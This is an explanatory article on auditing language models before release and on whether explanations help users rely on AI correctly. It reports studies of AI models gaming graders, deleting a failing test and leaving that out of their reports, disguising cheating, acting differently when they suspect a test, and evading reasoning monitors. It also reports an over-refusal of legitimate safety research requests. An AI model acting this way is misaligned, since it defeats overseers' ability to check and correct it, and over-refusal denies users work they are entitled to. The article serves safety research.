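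The list for the brain scans contained 30 concepts chosen in advance, and ICON can't identify a shortcut that isn't on its list. But developers can tell from a large unexplained share that something may be missing, which they can't do with older methods of this kind. The network may also represent a listed concept in a form too complicated for ICON to detect, so developers would have to investigate further before adding new concepts.

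## Auditing language models before release

Most of the methods above are for models that choose from a short list of answers, but a language model can receive any text and write any reply. As an agent it can also run commands, edit files and send messages, so nobody can list all the situations it will meet. Before release, developers audit the model, which means searching for harmful or unintended behaviour without knowing what form it will take. The fullest public accounts of audits are in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that companies publish with new models.

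A model can do well in these tests and still misbehave in use, because some behaviour is too rare to show up. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation in a million. The chance of seeing this at least once in 10,000 test conversations is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%,

but in 100 million conversations with users it would happen about 100 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected partners received because of its cybersecurity skills, describes an experiment on whether a model could exploit this gap deliberately. Researchers told several Claude models to take a harmless action in 1% of their replies and sampled 4,000 replies in each condition. The models never took the action unless the researchers supplied a random string or suggested a way of making a random choice. With the suggestion, Mythos Preview took it in 0.45%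 of replies. These models were therefore bad at misbehaving rarely on purpose, but an accidental fault can be rare without any such skill.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The term doesn't imply consciousness. Researchers call the awareness verbalised if the model writes, in its reply or its reasoning, that it may be being tested, and unverbalised if the only evidence is in its activations.

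Evaluation awareness has already prevented one developer from getting a formal outside assessment. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company asked Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to examine the model before its February release. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic wrote that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model.

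A model's suspicion that it is being tested can change what it does. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with o3, an older OpenAI model. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed the model's reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. Ordinary test results could therefore make the model look safer than it was.

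Apollo lists several other models that have speculated about being in a test, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. OpenAI's system card for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

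Sometimes a model suspects it is being tested only because the task is broken. In training, Opus 4.6 considered that it might be in a test when a database was empty and when a user asked it to prove a false theorem. Developers can remove some of these cues by fixing their tests, but a simulated emergency may still be recognisable however carefully they build it.

### Reasoning that leaves things out

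Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways around the task, not misleading patterns in the data) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who counted only the discussed shortcuts would have thought that the penalty was working well. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise a model's written reasoning.

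Reasoning can also be incomplete without such an accident. In one training task, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, small programs inside a document. It used them anyway and set an unused variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. Its written output never mentioned a grader, but a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of its activations repeatedly did, and they called the variable a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

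A careful reviewer could have found the false variable by reading the script. The descriptions also indicate a likely motive, which matters because a model that tries to fool its grader may do so elsewhere. However, Anthropic did not test whether the apparent reasoning about a grader influenced what the model wrote.

### From a transcript to an experiment

Training produces far more transcripts than people can read, so the researchers auditing Mythos Preview began by selecting some. They had found features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). They regularly sampled transcripts from training, recorded each feature's peak activation, and flagged a transcript if this peak was in the top 1% of a comparison set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers discarded those in which Mythos Preview was only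 reading about a concept or writing fiction. Then they read the most worrying ones.

In one flagged transcript, the model searched a computer for the files that would determine its score and eventually found them. A feature for "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. In another transcript, the model was supposed to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active while it considered doing this. The result was acceptable, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the workaround could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

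An active feature only suggests a hypothesis. To test one, researchers can steer the model by adding a chosen direction to its activations:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction.

They find the direction by comparing two sets of texts. If an activation averages (0.9, 0.4) in stories about calm people and (0.5, 0.4) in other stories, the direction for calmness is the difference, (0.4, 0), and steering with it changes only the first number. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

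Anthropic used steering to study why an earlier version of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. Researchers cut real transcripts off just before the destructive action and had the model continue them many times. Steering towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made it deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect. The activations in unsteered transcripts also showed more positive emotion and less caution in the steps before a destructive action. Because the experiment and the observations agree, this is one of the better-supported findings in the system card.

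It also shows why the experiment is necessary, since few people would have guessed that calmness was the risk. A feature's label can also mislead. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model refuse to continue, apparently because the danger became so prominent. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. An auditor who assumed that a stronger "unsafe" feature meant more unsafe behaviour would have predicted the wrong result.

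### What the audits found

The audit of Opus 4.6 helped explain the unprompted replies in Russian and the arithmetic tool that returned 492. It also examined why the model refused some reasonable requests for help with AI safety research. Earlier Claude models had refused about 60% of a set of such requests, and Opus 4.6 still refused 14%. In one case, a user wanted to disguise test prompts so that models would not recognise them as tests. The model replied that this would undermine safety evaluations, even though the disguise was meant to improve them.

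Researchers wondered whether the model's stated reason was a false excuse. They found that features for harmful and deceptive requests were active while the model was still reading the prompt, and they found no new features for concealment or false excuses where it gave its reason. Anthropic concluded that the model had mistaken the request for a harmful one.

The active features are better evidence for this conclusion than the missing ones, because an autoencoder may not have learned the relevant feature. In the audit of Mythos Preview, for example, the model had instructions to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention this in its report. Descriptions of its activations referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but researchers found no feature for a grader. Anthropic trusted the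 descriptions and suspected that its sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but the results from the two tools did not confirm each other on this point.

The most troubling cases in the Mythos Preview audit were attempts to hide wrongdoing, which Anthropic saw only in earlier versions of the model. In one case, the model had instructions not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. It accidentally wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it. It then widened the margin of error around the answer so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, as did features for avoiding suspicion when it chose the margin.

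The phrase about the margin comes from the model's written reasoning, so anyone who read that passage could have discovered the deception. The activations added evidence that the search itself had been an accident. In many other findings in the two system cards, behaviour or written reasoning also revealed the problem, and white-box tools helped researchers choose between an innocent explanation and a worse one.

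White-box tools were less useful for explaining why training had made some problems more common. Researchers compared Mythos Preview with the same model before its later stages of training and found that cheating on tasks and overeager actions had increased. They could not trace these increases to particular features, whose effects often changed during training. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data for typical commands or phrases led them to examples that had rewarded the behaviour.

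### Measuring a suspicion that the model doesn't mention

Anthropic also used descriptions of activations to estimate how often Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested without saying so. After removing all scenarios that openly referred to testing, researchers found that 7.6% of the model's turns showed evaluation awareness and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Apollo Research reports rates of 6.5% for unverbalised awareness and 0.8% for verbalised awareness. In about 2,700 turns from real programming work at Anthropic, the rate was about 0.3%.

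Nobody can check these figures against what the model "really" believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead tested whether the measure rises and falls when it should. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any one of them mentioned a test. This rule makes false alarms a serious concern. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a transcript would be

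1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%.

The actual rate in real programming conversations was 4%, or two out of 50, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a rate of 16% in a test of destructive programming and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. The rate was below 1% on conversations from Anthropic's public chat service.

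The measure also rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, although some of the differences were too small to be reliable.

But this measure can miss suspicion that the model expresses openly. In one simulation, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and discovers a secret it could use for blackmail. On this test, the descriptions showed awareness of being tested less often than the model's own words did, probably because they covered only 50 tokens of a long reply. The measure is therefore better for comparing tests than for estimating how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that auditors could ask the model afterwards whether it thought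 it was in a test, though a deceptive model might lie.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters mainly if it makes the model behave better. To check this, researchers steered Opus 4.6 and an early version of Mythos Preview against evaluation awareness and repeated a set of automated tests. One of the four steering directions moderately increased misbehaviour in Opus 4.6, mainly by making it more willing to follow harmful instructions. Rates of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero. Mythos Preview also misbehaved somewhat more when steered, but still less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

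These results are fairly reassuring about the worst kinds of behaviour, but not conclusive. In the blackmail test, steering almost eliminated verbalised awareness in Opus 4.6 but left a fairly high rate of unverbalised awareness, so the model may still have recognised the test. The increase in misuse is also ambiguous. Anthropic points out that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects bad intentions. If so, the model would also do this with real users, and suppressing it during testing would make the model look less safe than it is.

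### Looking for behaviour that researchers planted

Planting a behaviour in a model can show how often an audit misses a problem, just as planting defects did for heat maps. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find it. Three of the teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

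Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training texts included a made-up academic paper about reward models, which score another model's replies during training. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide this. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models, not just notice a bias such as the added chocolate.

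The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without access to the training data, it won 12 to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned known biases of reward models. The autoencoder's training texts did not contain the made-up paper, but the autoencoder had started as a copy of the audited model and so had indirect exposure to the paper.

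This is an advance, because earlier tools had succeeded largely by leading auditors to the training data that revealed the problem. But at least 85% of the audits still failed. The autoencoder had to be trained on a layer near the middle of the network, because the output of one trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. It also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found. The researchers had changed an earlier study's grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's activations, which is reasonable but favours tools of this kind.

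Access to the right data could make the autoencoder unnecessary. When agents could search the texts from the first stage of training, they often looked for "reward model" and found the made-up paper almost at once. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One model can't show whether a tool works in general. In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 models, most of whose hidden behaviours are less elaborate. They trained copies of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour either with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger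 method to train the model not to confess, which gives

14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, investigated each model 16 times with each tool, or 896 times per tool. In every investigation, it could also chat with the model it was investigating. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right, which is a generous rule.

Three of the tools change how the model produces text. Text completion drops the chat format, so the model continues a passage. User sampling makes it write the user's next message. Prefilling fixes the first words of its reply. The researchers tested each tool in a plain version, where the agent had to write every input, and an assisted version, where another model wrote many varied inputs.

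| Tool available besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Plain versions of these three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods. White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest group of models, those trained on documents and with the weaker method against confession. For this group, five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made little difference for models trained on conversations and with the weaker method. With the stronger method, they reduced success by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and 3.8 for models trained on conversations.

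How well text completion works also depends on how researchers planted the behaviour. On models trained on documents, the assisted version succeeded more than 80% of the time, probably because a model that has learned from documents about itself will readily write more of them. On models trained on conversations using the stronger method, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

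White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. In one group of runs, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with features from a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards regulation. It succeeded in 14 runs with descriptions of activations, but in 15 with each of two assisted black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but assisted user sampling revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked there.

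### Why good evidence may not help the investigator

Some tools produced useful evidence when researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

The agent never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. The assisted versions did better largely because they did this work for the agent.

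Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read summaries of automated tests asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and many of those questions followed up false leads from the summaries. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they did not have, so the agent investigated those faults and missed the planted one.

The agent could also have the right evidence and not understand it. One model faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for faked answers. The connection between the feature and the behaviour is much easier to see once someone has named the behaviour.

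The last difficulty resembles the heat map experiments, in which people looked at evidence of a shortcut and still recommended the model. More capable agents may reduce the gap. In the tests of damaged networks, models released since September 2026 did far better than earlier ones at a task that also required forming and testing hypotheses. The AuditBench results may therefore reflect the use of a small investigator model as much as the quality of the tools.

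### Whether planted behaviour resembles natural behaviour

In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace examined a more realistic kind of fault. They trained copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to give biased answers to medical questions. Some tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others chose low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent then investigated 163 of these models, first with black-box access and then with one of three white-box tools. A judge rated the agent's descriptions of the biases from 1 to 5.

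The benefit of the white-box tools depended on the bias. All three helped with race, but steering towards honesty lowered the average rating for age by 0.21 points. Black-box auditing worked best on models that mentioned the patient's sex, age or race in their reasoning (the correlation was 0.79). White-box tools should matter most when a model doesn't mention these traits, but this study doesn't show that they reliably help in those cases.

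Wang and colleagues also found that planting a behaviour can damage a model in ways that distort the test. They examined 80 models that an earlier study had trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes or no. In ordinary conversation, these models scored 85.7% as well as the original model, and their reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. In another set of 19 models, a tool that translates activations into likely next words revealed more about the planted behaviour when the model had kept more of its general knowledge. A white-box tool that fails on a damaged model may therefore still work on an undamaged one.

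A simple way to limit the damage is to mix the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

The model keeps the planted behaviour in full at q = 1 and loses it at q = 0. One model with the age bias showed it as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1. As q fell, that model's medical accuracy and reasoning moved closer to the original's. But more natural models were not always easier to audit. Race bias was more visible in the activations of models that kept more of their medical accuracy, while gender bias was less visible in models that kept more of their conversational ability.

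Narrow training may cause the opposite problem by leaving traces that make a planted behaviour too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a natural fault may be spread more widely. Planted behaviours can therefore make white-box tools look better or worse than they would be in a real audit. The results are more useful for comparing tools on the same models than for predicting how often an audit will succeed.

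The faults in the system cards arose naturally, but researchers rarely know their whole cause. The replies in Russian come closest to combining the advantages of natural and planted faults, since nobody had planted the behaviour and the hypothesis led to training data that anyone with access could check.

### The case for white-box access

External evaluators usually have less access than the developer's staff. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that they need more access because evaluation awareness is making black-box tests unreliable. It asks for the model's full written reasoning, its activations, permission to train the model further, and versions with weaker safeguards. It also argues that if a company steers a model to reduce evaluation awareness in its tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Apollo would benefit from such access, but it bases its argument on published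 experiments that others can judge.

Black-box tools worked best in AuditBench, and white-box tools often made no difference. These results don't necessarily contradict Apollo, whose main concern is models that behave well whenever they suspect a test. AuditBench's models have hidden behaviours that they won't admit to, but the researchers did not train them to respond to suspected tests in this way. If a model does, extra prompts may only produce more good behaviour, but steering offers a way to see how it behaves without the suspicion. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

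Apollo's claim that activations are harder to disguise through training than outputs is less certain. AuditBench's stronger training against confession targeted only what the models wrote, yet white-box tools did worse than chat alone on the resulting models. Developers could also make activations less reliable as evidence by training a model directly against a detector that reads them. Anthropic avoided this risk with Mythos Preview by never using feature activations as a training signal.

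The evidence is strongest for kinds of access that don't involve activations. The o3 experiment required researchers to edit the model's reasoning, and the best tools in AuditBench required them to control the format of the model's text. Ordinary customers often can't do either. Anthropic's public interface for Opus 4.6, for example, doesn't allow prefilling. Giving evaluators these controls would take fewer resources than giving them activations, and on present evidence it would help them find more hidden behaviours. Activations are worth adding when the model may detect that it is being tested, or when auditors have found bad behaviour and need to know whether it was accidental.

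## Whether explanations help people trust the right outputs

A doctor or loan officer who uses a model often has only minutes to decide whether to accept a single answer, while developers and auditors can spend weeks studying the model. An explanation shown with the answer is meant to help the user accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but the average benefit across dozens of experiments is small.

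### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish them because one can exist without the other. A nurse may distrust a hospital's scheduling program and still have to follow it. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, and reliance by recording whether people follow a system's advice.

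Neither measure shows whether the system deserved that trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines trust more strictly. A person trusts a model if they believe it will do a particular thing, such as diagnose correctly or avoid discriminating by race, and accept the risk that it won't. The paper calls this thing a contract, and a model is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep it.

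Trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it. Suppose a doctor trusts a program because its screens look professional. The doctor would trust it just as much if its diagnoses got worse, so the trust is unwarranted even if the program is excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

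Jacovi and colleagues propose a way to test whether people's trust in a model is warranted. Researchers measure how much people trust the model, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The more the trust changes with the model's ability, the more of it was warranted. By this standard, a good explanation should make people distrust a bad model.

Trust in a model can be warranted in two ways. A person may understand the model's reasoning and find that it meets their own standard of good reasoning, much as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respected studies. Or they may rely on a record of good results, as with a doctor whose diagnoses have usually been right. Judging the reasoning requires knowledge of the subject, so even a tiny decision tree can't give a layperson warranted trust in an expert decision. A good record warrants trust only if the tests resemble the cases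 the model will be used on.

### When more agreement adds no accuracy

Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People can fail at this in two ways, each with its own rate:

over-reliance = wrong answers that the person follows ÷ all wrong answers

under-reliance = right answers that the person rejects ÷ all right answers

(The NTSB used "overreliance" more loosely, for the Tesla driver's inattention.)

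Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI system that is right on 80 of them. The table uses invented numbers to compare the results with and without explanations.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 68 | 74 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Agreement with the AI | 78% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | 15% | 7.5% |
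| Over-reliance | 50% | 80% |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 78% |

In a yes-or-no task, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the question right, so the person is right 68 + 10 = 78 times without explanations and 74 + 4 = 78 times with them. The explanations led the person to accept six more of the AI's correct answers and six more of its wrong ones. A company that measured only agreement would consider the explanations a success, even though the person would have done slightly better by always following the AI.

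The same explanations would look useful with a better AI. If p is the share of questions that the AI gets right, then

accuracy = p × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − p) × (1 − over-reliance).

If the AI is right 95% of the time and the two rates stay the same, accuracy rises from 83% without explanations to 89% with them. Yet the person still follows 80% of the wrong answers. The explanations only made them agree more often with a system that is usually right, so a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that people got better at spotting mistakes.

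Agreement can also be a coincidence, because a person may have reached the same answer alone. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. Researchers can then calculate how often advice changes an answer for the better or fails to change it for the worse:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

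relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose the person in the example would have answered 75 questions correctly alone, 60 where the AI is right and 15 where it is wrong, and never changes an answer that matches the AI's. Without explanations, they correct 8 of their 20 mistakes where the AI is right (40%) and keep 10 of their 15 right answers where it is wrong (67%). With explanations, they correct 14 of the mistakes (70%) but keep only 4 of the right answers (27%). The explanations make them more willing to switch to the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong.

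### What the pooled studies found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. The abstract calls this relationship moderate, but the text calls it weak, which is the better word. The square of the correlation,

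0.196² ≈ 0.04,

means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The figure also doesn't show whether the systems deserved the extra trust.

Accuracy is a closer measure of whether people trust the right outputs. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments in which people chose between possible answers. The results are standardised differences, which are the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much accuracy varies from person to person. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 is 5 percentage points.

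People who received the AI's answers with explanations did better than people with no help, with an effect size of 0.52. Compared with people who received the AI's answers alone, the effect size was only 0.09, with a confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.16. With the same spread of scores, the AI's answers and explanations together would raise scores by about 5 percentage points, and the explanations would account for less than one of those points.

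Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is higher if, for example, the researchers didn't explain how they assigned people to groups. The benefit of adding explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The type of explanation made no reliable difference, whether it scored parts of the input, showed similar examples or described what would have changed the answer.

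An earlier version of the analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), covered 14 papers and also arrived at 0.09. The 2026 version covers 27 papers, which made the estimate more precise but no larger.

These averages cover very different tasks, and a few experiments had results far from the rest. Explanations might also have benefits other than accuracy, such as saving time or helping someone learn. But Haag couldn't account for each AI's accuracy, so, as the worked example suggests, some of the small gain may have come from people agreeing more often with systems that were usually right.

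### The cost of checking

The average effect of explanations can be near zero because some help and others do harm. In the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to improve appropriate reliance worked in seven, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six. Not all of these attempts involved explanations.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, describes a well-known case in which explanations did harm. Some participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, and others answered questions from a law school admission test. An AI about as accurate as the participants gave them advice. Some saw only its answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review. The advice improved people's accuracy, but the explanations did not improve it further. They made people more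 likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

By contrast, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports a case in which explanations helped. Participants had to find the right exit from a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. In some conditions, it also highlighted a path to that exit. The highlighted path made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve themselves, but it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in hard ones. Explanations that took more effort to understand helped less. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers paid more for right answers.

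The main difference is how easily people could use the explanation to check the answer. Anyone can follow a highlighted path and see whether it runs through a wall, which is much quicker than searching a large maze. A highlighted word in a review proves very little. "Great" may come from a sentence about how great the beer used to be, so a careful person still has to read the whole review.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the cost of checking against its benefit. In the simplest version, where a check always reveals a mistake and allows the person to correct it, checking is worthwhile if

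chance that the AI is wrong × cost of a wrong answer > cost of checking.

If the AI is wrong one time in five and a mistake costs the person 50 pence, checking an output saves them at most 10 pence on average. People who skip a check that takes more effort than that is worth are not necessarily careless. Designers can give people more reason to check by making checks easier or raising the penalty for mistakes, but an explanation that only sounds convincing does neither.

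Seeing how a model works can make people worse at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the weights of a model with few inputs were better at anticipating its predictions, but no more inclined to follow them. Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted people from noticing that the apartments were unusual. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, cites this as evidence that a readable model can give people a false sense of comfort.

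Better evidence may come from people who know the subject and want to win. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. For some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave the answer that counted.

One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An AI system reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered "carbon" with 93% confidence. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the answer is element

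(5 + 9) ÷ 2 = 7,

which is nitrogen. The explanation made the mistake easy to find, while the confidence score was misleading. The players kept their own answer of nitrogen, which the other AI system had confirmed.

Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. But Gor and colleagues did not assign the explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. Players also trusted features such as quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. When one AI system repeated the players' own wrong answer, players failed to take up correct advice 64.5% of the time.

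### Fact-checking with the evidence at hand

Language models can justify their answers in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than a heat map. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on 208 people. Each participant judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI got right. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The screen showed the verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict.

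The researchers divided the participants into three groups. One saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and percentage. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. In early trials, participants had instead judged the claims themselves, but they concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI.

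| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

Explaining the verdict seems to have made people use right and wrong verdicts more, by about the same amount, and explaining the certainty seems to have made them use both less. But these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The study was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so it doesn't rule out a small one like Haag's average.

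The explanations had a much clearer effect on how much people read. Participants who saw one were far less likely to open every document, but made about the same decisions. Reading less could save time. But the explanations in this study always supported the AI's verdict, even when it was wrong, so reading less could also be risky when the documents contain something the explanation leaves out.

Having the documents on the same screen probably helped. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10 to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. In this study, all but three participants opened at least one document. Some participants said comparing an explanation with the documents helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. However, everyone received the same fee of £4.50, so a bad decision did not reduce their pay. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the study therefore tests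 reliance more than trust.

Across all participants, those who trusted the AI more also used its verdicts more, with a correlation of 0.43. But the paper reports negative correlations within each of the three groups. Since the groups differed little in trust or in their use of the verdicts, these results can hardly both be right, and the study is weak evidence on how trust and reliance are related.

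### When demonstrated reliability is enough

If explanations add so little to people's judgement, perhaps users should rely on test results instead. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because experience showed that it did. Other treatments had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that verifying a medical system's accuracy for a particular use matters more than explaining how it works.

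In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. A belief can be justified because it comes from a reliable process, even if nobody can say how the process works. Krishnan adds that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as preventing discrimination, and can often achieve that in other ways. For example, a bank could compare its model's error rates for different groups of borrowers.

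Test results can be strong evidence. Suppose a diagnostic program makes no dangerous mistake on 3,000 randomly chosen patients. If it actually made such mistakes in 0.1% of cases, the chance of this clean record would be

0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%.

The hospital can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.1% without knowing anything about how the program works inside. But this applies only to patients like those in the test, and only to mistakes the test can detect.

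A good track record can justify trust in devices such as electrocardiogram machines, because doctors can compare the results with reality and conditions change little. It could not justify trust in the pneumonia model, because the model's mistake about asthma agreed with the hospital's records. A proper test would have required sending asthmatic patients home to see how many died. A good record is also not enough where the law gives rejected borrowers a right to reasons, however accurate the model is.

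Shen goes further than London and Krishnan, arguing that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a model at will is both. In this account, evaluating trust means estimating

P(the model keeps its contract | the evidence about its behaviour),

the probability that the model will do what people trust it to do, given what they know about how it behaves. Someone who can run the model on any task and any data can collect such evidence directly, so they don't need to see inside. Reading the internals is not enough for a complex system, just as a careful programmer doesn't trust a long program without running it.

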